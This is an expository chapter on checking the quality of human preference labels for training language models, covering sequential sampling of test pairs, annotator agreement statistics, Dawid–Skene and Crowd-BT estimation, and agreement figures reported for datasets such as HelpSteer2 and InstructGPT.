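A test with a fixed number of pairs wastes some of them on annotators whose result is already clear. For example, an annotator who gets the first six pairs of a 30-pair test wrong does not need to see the other 24. Manufacturers had the same problem when they inspected shipments, and they solved it with acceptance sampling. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to labelled data. An expert inspects some of the labels in a batch, and the company uses the results to accept or reject the whole batch without estimating its exact error rate.

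The company first chooses an error rate that it is happy to accept, a higher one that it wants to reject, and the risk it will run of rejecting a good batch or accepting a bad one. Between the two error rates is an indifference zone, where either decision will do. These choices determine a sampling plan, of which there are three kinds:

- In single sampling, the expert inspects a fixed number of labels, and the company rejects the batch if more than a set number are wrong.
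- In double sampling, the expert inspects a smaller number and takes a second sample only if the first is inconclusive.
- In sequential sampling, the expert inspects labels one at a time and stops as soon as the errors so far are few enough to accept the batch or numerous enough to reject it.

The same method works for an annotator's answers to test pairs. A wrong answer is 5.5 times as likely from the half-careful annotator above as from the fully careful one (27.5% against 5%), while a right answer is only 0.76 times as likely (72.5% against 95%). The company multiplies these ratios together as the answers come in, flags the annotator if the product exceeds 59, and passes them if it falls below 0.057. These limits keep the risks of error about the same as with a pass mark of 26 out of 30. An annotator passes after 11 right answers in a row, after 18 answers with one mistake, or after 26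 with two. An annotator is flagged after a third mistake within the first six answers or a fourth within the first 14. On average, the test takes about 17 pairs for a careful annotator and about 16 for a half-careful one, instead of 30.

Klie and colleagues found savings of a similar size. For batches of 1,000 labels, sequential sampling cut the number of inspections by up to about half compared with estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. They also simulated the plans on two datasets whose errors earlier researchers had counted. Under a strict plan, which accepts a 1% error rate and rejects 3%, single sampling required 585 sentences from CoNLL 2003, a collection of text with tagged names. Sequential sampling needed only 92 on average, because 6.4% of the sentences contained errors, well above the 3% that the plan rejects. The saving was smaller on IMDB, a set of film reviews,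 where the number of inspections fell from 682 to 462, because the 2% error rate lay in the middle of the indifference zone.

Sequential sampling can take very long in borderline cases. With a more relaxed plan on IMDB, it took an average of 620 inspections without a cap and 155 with one. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend stopping when the sample reaches the size of the single-sampling plan and applying that plan's decision rule. A company that tests annotators should also use this cap, because an uncapped test would go on longest for annotators in the indifference zone.

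For acceptance sampling, Klie and colleagues assume that an expert can mark each label as right or wrong, but even a fully careful annotator will contradict the expert on many ordinary preference pairs. A plan that rejects batches with 3% errors would therefore reject nearly all honest preference work. The company has to set both limits by the rate at which careful annotators fail the same items, as in the example above, or inspect only pairs with a clear answer. The method also assumes that errors are independent, which Klie and colleagues say needs further validation. Fatigue violates this assumption because a tired annotator makes mistakes in clusters, and a sequential test that finishes in the first hour will miss them.

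### Where to put the test pairs

An entry test stops careless annotators before they produce any labels, and the company pays for it only once. But it measures how people work when they are trying to get the job. Hettiachchi and colleagues compared entry testing with continuous testing in an experiment on Mechanical Turk, where workers drew boxes around faces in photographs. After each test image, workers saw how accurate their boxes were. One group had all its test images at the start. A second had one test image for every four ordinary ones, with an offset that made the positions hard to predict. A third was tested often at first and less often later, on images 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, following the Fibonacci sequence up to the 50th image, and then once for every 19 ordinary images.

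The three groups had almost the same average accuracy, between 75.5% and 75.7%, compared with 73.7% for workers who had no tests. Among workers with only upfront tests, quality declined as they completed more images, just as it did without any tests. Quality stayed steady with either kind of continuous testing. The front-loaded pattern of continuous testing used fewer test images, 11 in the first 100 instead of 20.

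Many workers in the tested groups left after a few images. Hettiachchi and colleagues see this as a good sign, since some may have left because of the quality checks. But it also complicates the comparison, since quality may have stayed steady partly because the worst workers had gone. Some of the benefit may also not carry over to hidden test pairs, which give no feedback. Still, an entry test alone cannot detect an annotator who becomes careless later, which is reason enough to keep testing. Testing most heavily at the start seems the best compromise, because that is when the company knows least about an annotator.

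In a later version of the experiment, a worker who failed a test image immediately received another. The tests continued until the worker passed one, or had failed three in a row and had a low overall average. Average accuracy rose to 79.3%. The researchers had also added bonuses and a display of each worker's current accuracy, so we can't credit the extra tests with all of the improvement. Giving more tests to workers whose reliability is in doubt follows the same logic as sequential sampling.

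Test pairs should appear at random positions. If every tenth item is a test, an annotator who notices the pattern can read only those items and click through the rest. Potato can also make each item a test with a probability of, say, 10%. This removes the pattern but leaves the number of tests to chance. In 100 items, an annotator would typically see between seven and 13 tests, and sometimes only four. It is better to divide the work into blocks of, for example, 50 items and place five test pairs at random positions within each block. Annotators then all answer the same number of tests and can't tell when the next one is due.

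### What the tests cost and when to replace them

Test pairs use paid time that could go to new labels. If one item in five is a test, each ordinary label costs 25% more, and if one in 20 is, about 5% more. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, studies this trade-off for workers who estimate quantities such as prices. Hettiachchi and colleagues summarise the paper's rule of thumb as follows. When a company judges workers on the test items alone, the number of test items should be about the square root of the number of labels each worker provides, which is ten tests for 100 labels and 30 for 900. The rule is designed to make the combined answer of several workers as accurate as possible. A company that wants to judge individuals, who may lose work as a result, has reason to use more tests.

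The cost per useful label also includes the cost of labels the company throws away. Suppose that 10% of annotators are half-careful, each annotator judges 90 ordinary pairs and ten test pairs, and the company discards all the work of anyone who gets fewer than eight test pairs right. Without tests, 95 of every 100 labels it pays for would be carefully judged. With tests, it keeps about 84 ordinary labels per 100 paid items, of which 82 are carefully judged. The share of kept labels that are careful rises from 95% to 97.6%, but each careful label costs 16% more.

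Filtering after payment always has this effect, because it removes careless labels without adding careful ones. It is worth the money only if the careless labels would have done more harm than the lost labels would have done good. Tests justify their cost more easily if they make annotators work more carefully, or if an early failure keeps someone from labelling thousands more pairs.

Test pairs also become less useful with repeated use. If one in ten items is a test, an annotator who completes 3,000 items answers 300 test pairs, and would see each pair in a pool of 100 three times. Workers who share what they see can also learn to recognise a small fixed set. The company should keep adding new pairs, retire old ones after a set number of uses, and compare annotators' accuracy on old and new pairs. If annotators do much better on old pairs than on new ones of the same difficulty, they are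 probably answering the old ones from memory.

Potato can add test items automatically. In its sample settings, an ordinary item becomes a test item once three annotators have labelled it and all three agree. Later annotators label it as part of their normal work, so these tests require no extra items. The annotators whose answers created the key are not tested on it, because they would only be agreeing with themselves. Early and late annotators are therefore tested on different sets of added items, so Potato reports accuracy on the original test items separately, as the fairer comparison.

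Three matching preference labels are weak evidence of a clear answer, because three annotators clicking at random would all agree 25% of the time. The company should therefore put each promoted pair through the same expert review as any other candidate.

### Pairs whose answer is known only on average

Test pairs don't work when a company can't choose what people judge. Chatbot users who occasionally see two responses and pick one are judging answers to their own questions, which have no answer key. For this situation, Cai and Li propose in *Users as Annotators* that the platform take one response from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. The weaker model may give the better answer in any single comparison, but over many comparisons an attentive user should choose the stronger model's response more often than not.

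Let μ (the Greek letter mu) be the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model. The formula for a single pair then also holds for the average:

P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

The platform only needs to know how often each user chose the stronger model. It does not have to look at the prompts or responses.

This simplicity makes the labels ambiguous. If a user chooses the stronger model 60% of the time, the user may be fully attentive (η = 1) and the gap between the models small (μ = 0.6). Or the stronger model may always be better (μ = 1) and the user may be judging only a fifth of the comparisons (η = 0.2). Both cases would produce the same data, so collecting more labels cannot distinguish them. Cai and Li mostly avoid the problem by assuming that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few tens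 of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts.

A small error in μ does little harm if the platform only wants to rank users, because it scales everyone's estimated attentiveness by the same factor. Differences in μ between users are more serious. A fully attentive user who asks easy questions, which both models answer well, may choose the stronger model only 55% of the time (μ = 0.55). A user with harder questions and μ = 0.75 would choose it equally often with an attentiveness of 0.2. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by topic, estimating each user's μ with a reward model, or adding prior assumptions about it. Grouping recovered the two values of μ well in a test on simulated users whose groups were known.

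The method also needs far more labels than test pairs do. At μ = 0.7, a fully attentive user differs from a random clicker by 20 percentage points, which is about 1.8 standard errors with 20 labels and 4 with 100. A half-attentive user is halfway between the two, so even with 100 labels they are only about 2 standard errors from either. Roughly five such comparisons give as much information as one test pair with p = 0.95. However, every comparison is also a real label, so the method costs the platform nothing extra.

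Cai and Li estimate attentiveness with an algorithm called expectation-maximization. The simplest version has two types of user, casual and attentive. The algorithm starts with a guess about how common each type is and how attentive its members are, then uses each user's choices to calculate the probability that they belong to each type. For example, if half of all users click at random and half are fully attentive and choose the stronger model 70% of the time (μ = 0.7), a user who chose the stronger model 14 times out of 20 has an 84% probability of being attentive. For a user who chose it 12 times, the probability is 49%. The algorithm then uses these probabilities as weights to recalculate the size and average attentiveness of each type. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

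In simulations with μ = 0.8 and two types of user, the estimates of these population figures were off by up to 12% with 200 users and 50 labels each, and by up to 1.3% with 400 users and 100 labels each. Even when the population estimates are accurate, the method can still misjudge individual users. Its accuracy in identifying the more attentive half of users rose steadily as μ increased from 0.6 to 0.9.

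Cai and Li then tested whether filtering improves a trained model. They simulated 400 users with up to 50 labels each, dropped the 20% of users with the lowest estimated attentiveness, and used DPO to train a model on the remaining labels. They measured how often the model's responses scored higher after training than before.

| Model trained | Source of prompts | Attentiveness of users | Win rate, all users | Win rate, after filtering |
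|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | UltraFeedback | Two types | 63% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | UltraFeedback | Continuous | 58% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HelpSteer3 | Two types | 67% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HelpSteer3 | Continuous | 67% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | Two types | 52% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | Continuous | 51% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HelpSteer3 | Two types | 58% | 66% |
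| Llama-3.1-8B | HelpSteer3 | Continuous | 56% | 60% |

*Results from Cai and Li. "Two types" means 20% of users with an attentiveness of 0.2 and 80% with 0.98. "Continuous" means a spread of values with an average of 0.75.*

Filtering raised the win rate in all eight comparisons, by one to eight points. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed much less and sometimes fell slightly. Removing a fifth of users worked best when most were attentive, and stricter filtering worked better when more of them were casual.

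The gap between the two models mattered as well. Filtering raised the win rate from 58% to 64% when μ was 0.98, and from 60% to 64% when μ was 0.74. The win rate stayed at 59% when both responses came from the same model (μ = 0.5), because the choices then carry no information about attention. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness, which is known only in a simulation, gave 67% in all three cases. However, Cai and Li cite evidence that DPO learns less well when the rejected responses are much worse than the chosen ones, so a very large gap also has a drawback.

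All the users in this experiment were simulated. The attentive ones always chose the response that a reward model scored higher, so they never disagreed with one another. The researchers also used reward scores to calculate μ and to decide the win rates. The experiment therefore shows that the method can remove random labels and that a model trained without them agrees better with the reward model that supplied the remaining labels. With real people, μ would probably be lower, because careful users often disagree when two responses are close in quality, and the method would need more labels. It would also mark down anyone who honestly prefers the weaker model's style, while a user who always picks the longer response would look attentive whenever the stronger model tends to write more.

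## Comparing annotators with one another

Test pairs cover only a small part of an annotator's work, and somebody has to establish the correct answers first. A cross-check needs no answer key, because the company compares annotators' labels with one another and looks for annotators who agree with the others less often than they should.

### Running a cross-check

The procedure has four steps:

1. Give some pairs to several annotators. Mix the groups so that each annotator shares pairs with many different colleagues, and shuffle the order of the two responses separately for each person.
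2. Calculate how often each annotator's label matches the other labels on the same pair, leaving out the annotator's own.
3. Correct the result for the agreement that random labels would produce.
4. Compare annotators who worked on similar pairs, and have someone read the work of those who fall far below the rest.

Leaving out the annotator's own label makes a large difference in small groups. Suppose three people label each pair, and the company compares each of them with the majority of all three. On pairs with p = 0.7, a random clicker would match this majority 71% of the time, because their own vote helps decide it. A fully careful annotator would match it only 79% of the time.

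Having several annotators label the same pair costs more money. If a tenth of the pairs go to five annotators each and the rest to one, the company buys 40% more labels than if every pair went to one. Many projects skip this overlap. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) reports that two well-known preference datasets, Anthropic's HH and PRISM, have one annotator per prompt, so nobody can cross-check their labels. The paper's new dataset, Community Alignment, has at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts, though its purpose is to study how preferences differ, not to catch careless annotators.

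### Correcting for chance

Suppose Ana and Ben label the same 100 pairs:

| | Ben chose the first | Ben chose the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana chose the first | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ana chose the second | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 70 pairs, but two people who never read anything would also agree on many. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, subtracts this chance agreement:

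κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.7. Pₑ is the agreement we would expect if both annotators labelled at random but kept their overall proportions. Ana chooses the first response half the time and Ben 60% of the time, so Pₑ = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and κ = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement and pools everyone's labels:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

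Ana and Ben disagree on 30% of pairs, so Dₒ = 0.3. Together they gave 200 labels, 110 for the first response and 90 for the second. Two labels drawn from this pool differ with probability 2 × (110/200) × (90/199) = 0.497, which is Dₑ. Alpha is therefore also about 0.4. Its advantage is that it works for any number of annotators, even if each labelled only some of the pairs.

*Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) uses both statistics. Three researchers agreed on definitions and examples, then rated how harmful 1,000 responses were. Kappa was between 0.91 and 0.95 for each pair of researchers, and alpha was 0.95 for the group. Agreement on preference labels is much lower unless someone first removes the disagreements.

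On a graded scale, where an annotator can mark a response as slightly or much better, a weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With the usual quadratic weights, a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

When annotators choose between two responses in random order, chance agreement is close to 50%. Kappa is then about twice the raw agreement minus one, and correcting for chance hardly changes which annotators rank highest. The correction matters much more when one label is rare. In *CompOrca* (2026), a language model checked a large set of training data five times and flagged responses that did not comply with the prompt. Any two passes agreed on about 98% of the responses, but each pass flagged only about 3% of them, so two sets of random flags would agree about 94% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.68, and only 1.28% of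 the data received a flag in all five passes. A preference project would have the same problem with a rarely used option such as "neither response is valid".

These statistics have no universal pass mark. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers assessed 900 responses from AI assistants, with about five assessments per response. The average alpha between a worker and the mean of the others was 0.32. A worker with that score was therefore typical in this study, although the score alone might suggest carelessness.

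### Why careful annotators often disagree

Two careful annotators agree if both choose the first response or both choose the second:

P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

If each annotator has a probability p = 0.7 of preferring a given response in a pair, two annotators will agree 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09). At p = 0.95, they will agree 90.5% of the time. These figures are ceilings, because more care would not raise them. An annotator who clicks at random agrees with any other annotator 50% of the time.

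With n pairs, the random clicker's measured agreement has a standard error of 0.5/√n. To make the gap between 50% and 58% as large as two standard errors, the company needs 1/0.08², or about 156 pairs. The gap between 50% and 90.5% needs only about six. Comparing each annotator with four colleagues per pair instead of one reduces these numbers:

| Preference probability (p) | Two careful annotators agree | Pairs needed, one colleague per pair | Pairs needed, four colleagues per pair |
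|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 52% | 2,500 | 700 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 156 | 58 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 10 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 6 | 5 |

*Pairs needed to separate a random clicker from a fully careful annotator by two standard errors, if all the colleagues are careful.*

Extra colleagues help because their differences in taste average out, but the annotator's own taste still affects the comparison. At p = 0.7, the number therefore never falls below 25, however many colleagues label each pair.

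Two standard errors is also a small margin. With 156 pairs and a pass mark halfway between 50% and 58%, the company would miss about one random clicker in six and flag about one careful annotator in six. Separating half-careful annotators from fully careful ones by the same margin takes more pairs, about 625 at p = 0.7 and about 20 at p = 0.95. If the colleagues are careless as well, everyone's agreement moves towards 50% and the company needs even more pairs.

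Replacing the colleagues with an expert doesn't remove the problem. In the model of Liu and colleagues, an annotator with attentiveness η agrees with an expert with probability

1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2)

where pₑ is the chance that the expert chooses the first response. If the expert's tastes run against the public's, say p = 0.7 and pₑ = 0.3, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 42% of the time and looks worse than a random clicker.

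Liu and colleagues also used four real preference datasets to calculate how many labels an expert would have to inspect per annotator. On three of them, even an ideal test, given the preference probability of every pair, required between 100 and 500 labels. The fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner, required far fewer. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert checking them weekly would have to relabel a large part of the work. They point out that a company that can afford this could have the experts do the annotation, and would then need a way to check the experts.

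Cross-checks on individuals should therefore use clear pairs, like the test pairs. The company only needs to know that careful people will agree, not which response is better. It can choose pairs in advance for which a reward model scores one response much higher, or it can count afterwards only the pairs on which all of an annotator's colleagues chose the same response. Suppose a careful annotator has a 95% chance of choosing the more popular response on half the pairs and a 60% chance on the other half. Four careful colleagues will be unanimous on 81% of the clear pairs and 16% of the close ones, so 84% of the unanimous pairs will be clear. Close pairs are still worth giving to several people to learn how opinion divides, but they are almost useless for judging any one annotator.

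### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Agreement rates can show how attentive each annotator is, not just who is below average, even when no one knows the right answers. Suppose every pair is so clear that careful people never differ. Two annotators with attentiveness η₁ and η₂ then agree with probability 1/2 + η₁η₂/2, so doubling their agreement rate and subtracting one gives η₁η₂. If Ana and Ben agree on 80% of pairs, Ana and Cem on 70%, and Ben and Cem on 65%, the three products are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The only positive values that fit are about 0.89 for Ana, 0.67 for Ben and 0.45 for Cem.

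Dawid–Skene estimation extends this idea to many annotators and to different kinds of mistake. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published it in 1979, for combining doctors' assessments of patients. For preference labels, it applies expectation-maximization, as Cai and Li do with chatbot users:

1. Start with the votes. If four out of five annotators chose the first response, give it an 80% probability of being the right answer.
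2. Use these probabilities to estimate two rates for each annotator: how often they choose the first response when it is right, and how often they choose the second when that is right.
3. Recalculate the probability for each pair, now giving more weight to reliable annotators.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

In the third step, one accurate annotator can outweigh two less accurate ones. Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. Ana chooses the first response and the others choose the second. If each response was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, the odds in favour of the first are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, an 80% probability.

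Two rates per annotator also expose fixed habits. Someone who always clicks the first response has a rate of 100% on pairs where the first is right and 0% on the others. Their label is equally likely whichever answer is right, so it has no effect on the result. The method can also learn to reverse a saboteur's labels. However, the data would fit equally well if every answer were swapped and every reliable annotator were a saboteur. Starting from the votes favors the correct solution, assuming most people do better than chance.

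A bigger problem for preference data is that Dawid–Skene assumes each pair has one right answer. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response in a pair (p = 0.7), ten careful annotators split seven to three, and the method has estimated that each annotator is right 70% of the time. The odds that the popular response is correct are then (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The method therefore gives that response a 97% probability of being correct, even though the split reflects a difference in taste, and it counts the three annotators' honest dissent against their estimated accuracy.

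Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues proposed in 2013, allows for close calls. It gives every response a score, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and every annotator a reliability, q:

P(annotator chooses the first) = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Here p comes from the two scores. This is the coin-flip model rewritten with η = 2q − 1, so q is 1 for a fully careful annotator, 0.5 for a random clicker and 0 for a saboteur. A program can fit it by alternately estimating the scores with the reliabilities fixed and the reliabilities with the scores fixed. Dissent on a close pair now lowers an annotator's estimated reliability only a little. An unpopular choice at p = 0.95 is ten times as likely from a random clicker as from a careful annotator, but at p = 0.6 it is only 1.25 times as likely.

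Crowd-BT estimates scores well only when each response appears in several comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes such data for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields six to 36 comparisons. But comparisons from one ranking are not independent, since a careless ranking makes all of them unreliable. Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so a pair's scores must be estimated from its own few labels unless a reward model supplies the scores.

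### Shared habits and copied answers

Both methods assume that annotators make mistakes independently. Once we know the right answer, or the scores, one annotator's error should not help us predict another's. This assumption fails if many annotators share a shortcut.

Suppose five people label a set of clear pairs in which the longer response is better 60% of the time. Two read carefully and always agree. The other three always pick the longer response. Each of these three matches the other four annotators 80% of the time on average, while each careful annotator does so only 70% of the time. Dawid–Skene would widen this gap, because the answer key that best fits these labels is "the longer response is right". It would rate the three as 100% accurate and the careful annotators as 60% accurate. If only one annotator had this habit and the other four were careful, that annotator's low agreement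 with the rest would be easy to spot.

Even two annotators can raise their agreement rates by copying each other. If a group of five has two random clickers who copy each other's labels and three careful annotators, each copier matches the other four 62.5% of the time on average on pairs with p = 0.7, because one of the four is the accomplice. The careful annotators average 54%. Random assignment helps because accomplices then rarely see the same pair. The company should also compare annotators two at a time and investigate agreement that is too high. Two honest people would match on all of 20 pairs with p = 0.7 only about once in 54,000 tries.

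Discussion between annotators has a similar but milder effect. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project in which people compared summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may well have improved their judgement, but it also meant that their labels were no longer independent evidence.

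AI tools are the hardest case for cross-checks, because looking for low agreement cannot catch workers who outsource their judgments to a model. *HumanAgencyBench* found an alpha of 0.58 between OpenAI's model o3 and the mean human score, compared with 0.32 for the average worker. A worker who pasted every item into such a model could therefore have ranked near the top in a cross-check. Several workers who did so would also raise one another's agreement scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that language models tend to agree with each other more than human annotators do.

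### Agreement rates in published datasets

In the 2020 summarisation project, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. We can tell little from that rate alone about how careful they were, because we would expect the same rate from fully careful annotators if every pair had p = 0.83 and from annotators who guessed on 30% of items if every pair had p = 0.97.

On a subset of the data, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (± 4 points), and annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (± 2). If the researchers were careful and the annotators had guessed on a fifth of the items, annotators should have agreed with the researchers only about 68% of the time. So there is little sign of carelessness, and most of the disagreement probably came from the summaries. Taking the most common label of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%,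 close to the 78% that the formula predicts for careful people who differ independently.

InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening evidently did not produce the agreement, although OpenAI had also screened for qualities other than agreement, such as sensitivity to harmful text. OpenAI also cross-checked whole groups by dividing the annotators into five, training reward models on four groups and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the new group's preferences, compared with 72.4% for the annotators whose labels they had learned from, so no group can have had wildly different standards.

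*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which it calls poor. The company had chosen workers for the quality of their conversations with the AI, without filtering them on agreement, and thought their work probably improved over time. Without a figure for how often the researchers agreed with one another, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from carelessness.

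Asking for a single overall preference may have lowered agreement in some projects, because each annotator must decide how much risk to accept in exchange for helpfulness. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave an overall preference. When they judged the two qualities separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety.

Agreement is similar in later datasets. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of diverging preferences, kept every annotation and found a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 students in a graduate course relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 data, with two students labeling each pair. The students gave the same answer 59% of the time, compared with Anthropic's 63%, but they could also answer "no preference", which lowers chance agreement from 50% to about 36%.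 After correcting for chance, the students' agreement was higher than Anthropic's, with a weighted kappa of 0.40.

The same students also rated each response separately, and the pairs they strongly disagreed on were mostly different in the two exercises. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few pairs are ambiguous in every format, but this is weak evidence with only two labels per pair. Two careful people will differ on a pair with p = 0.7 about 42% of the time, so many pairs that are equally ambiguous in both exercises would seem clear in only one by chance.

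### Agreement with researchers as a hiring test

To choose annotators for InstructGPT, OpenAI had candidates rank responses and flag sensitive text, then compared their answers with those of its researchers. It used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff, alongside other criteria and its own judgement.

A strict 75% cutoff would have been severe. Suppose a candidate's true agreement rate on the rankings were 72.6%, the rate among the annotators OpenAI eventually used. On a test of 50 comparisons, this candidate would reach 75% only about one time in three. A company that wants a strict cutoff should first measure how often its researchers agree with each other on the same items, and set the cutoff below that rate.

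Whether it makes sense to compare annotators with one another depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Testing annotators against the designers' answers fits the first role. Agreement between annotators is a reasonable check in the first role, and in the second if the evidence concerns an objective fact. Coyne considers agreement statistics inappropriate for annotators who represent the public, or whose labels are evidence of what the public thinks, because such people have no reason to agree. A company might accept this and still cross-check annotators on very clear pairs, where even people with very different values should give the same answer.

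### How selecting labels inflates agreement

Suppose five annotators each flip a coin to choose between two responses, without reading either. At least three of the five labels must match, so if the company keeps only the three labels that agree most, it can report 100% agreement on every pair.

For several well-known datasets, the reported agreement was measured after this kind of selection. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), three annotators first rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed most. The vendor also removed the work of annotators whom it distrusted or who often disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining ratings still differed too much. Together, these steps removed about half of the annotations.

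*HelpSteer2-Preference* applied similar rules to direct comparisons, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. It kept the three closest labels for each task and dropped the 10% of tasks where those labels still spanned more than two points. It then dropped tasks whose average rounded to zero. Dsouza and Kovatchev also recalculated agreement after removing the pairs with the largest disagreements.

| Labels | Kappa before selection | Kappa after selection |
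|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 0.489 | 0.843, or 0.878 without ties |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, preferences | 0.40 | 0.64 |

*Weighted kappa before and after the removal of labels or pairs that disagreed.*

Some of the rise in the first row may reflect better labels, because the HelpSteer2 team clarified its guidelines along the way. The published figures don't separate any such improvement from the effect of selection. *HelpSteer2-Preference* presents its own increase as a sign that removing outliers is effective at improving agreement, but removing outliers raises agreement by construction.

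The final kappa of 0.843 is weak evidence that NVIDIA's annotators agreed, because the filtering rule can produce a similar value from random labels. Suppose three annotators choose at random among the six options of that scale, and the company drops every task where the labels span more than two points. The remaining labels have a weighted kappa of about 0.8. However, the rule would discard 72% of the random tasks, while NVIDIA discarded only 10%. That lower rate and the raw kappa of 0.489 show that NVIDIA's annotators were clearly not choosing at random.

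For the successor dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, again collected three to five labels per task, kept the closest three and excluded tasks where these spanned more than two points. They report a weighted kappa of 0.890 after these steps and credit strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers. Unlike the paper on the older dataset, theirs does not give the figure for all labels, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed. They compare 0.890 with 0.878 for the older dataset, but their figure appears to include ties, so the closer comparison is with the older dataset's 0.843.

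Even a difference between two selected figures can be misleading. In HelpSteer3-Preference, weighted kappa is 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for multilingual ones. The annotators of the general prompts, who worked for a different vendor, also gave stronger verdicts. Weighted kappa measures disagreement relative to the overall spread of the labels, and stronger verdicts widen that spread. If the general part had exactly as much disagreement as the multilingual part, its wider spread alone would raise kappa from 0.857 to about 0.90.

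Dropping contested labels may still be a sensible way to prepare training data. But to measure agreement honestly, a company should calculate it before removing any data and report how much it removed. It can also give a sample of the remaining pairs to new annotators. If the original annotators were the five coin-flippers, the new labels would match theirs half the time.

### Peer agreement compared with known answers

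Paying or ranking annotators by their agreement with others also changes how they work. Huang and Fu (2013), in *Enhancing reliability using peer consistency evaluation in human computation*, compared this approach with evaluation against known answers and found that peer evaluation could lead to even better results. Workers also did significantly better when told that their answers would later be the standard for evaluating others, even if nobody evaluated them.

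This is encouraging for companies that can't afford many test pairs, but it concerns only the quality of the work done under each system. A system can motivate people well and still be poor at identifying the few who remain careless.

When 70% of careful annotators prefer the same response in a pair (p = 0.7), annotators who report their own taste match a careful colleague 58% of the time. Those who correctly guess the more popular response and choose it match the colleague 70% of the time. A bonus for agreement therefore pays people to predict the majority and hide their own preference. Even if they read both responses attentively, the company receives guesses about which response is more popular, when it asked which one each annotator prefers.

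## Asking the same annotator twice

Cross-checks penalize annotators for honest differences in taste. A repeat check avoids this by comparing an annotator's label with the one they gave the same item earlier. It doesn't require an answer key or a second annotator.

### Repeats, swaps and cycles

The simplest repeat check shows the annotator the same pair again later. Someone who reads both responses and has a settled preference will choose the same one both times, while someone who clicks at random will do so half the time. But an annotator who always clicks the first response also gives the same label twice, and so passes the check.

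The company catches this habit by swapping the two responses before showing the pair again. An annotator who always clicks the first response will then never choose the same response twice. Swapping also helps catch people who do this only some of the time. For example, someone who reads half of the pairs and clicks the first response on the rest will match on 75% of the unswapped repeats but only 50% of the swapped ones. If the company swaps half of its repeats, a gap between the two rates suggests a position habit, since random clicking lowers both rates equally.

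The company can also look for cycles. It takes three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, and asks the annotator to compare each pair. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has produced a cycle, and no ranking of the three responses fits those choices. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so an annotator who clicks at random produces a cycle a quarter of the time. The order within each pair also matters. An annotator who always clicks the first response produces a cycle every time if A appears before B, B before C and C before A, but never does if the last comparison shows A before C instead.

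| Annotator | Same label, unswapped repeat | Same response, swapped repeat | Cycle in three comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully careful, settled preferences | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Attentiveness 0.8 | 82% | 82% | 9% |
| Attentiveness 0.5 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 19% |
| Random clicker | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always clicks the first response | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 100% | 0% |

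*Calculated for annotators who flip a coin whenever they are not paying attention. The last column assumes that A appears before B, B before C and C before A.*

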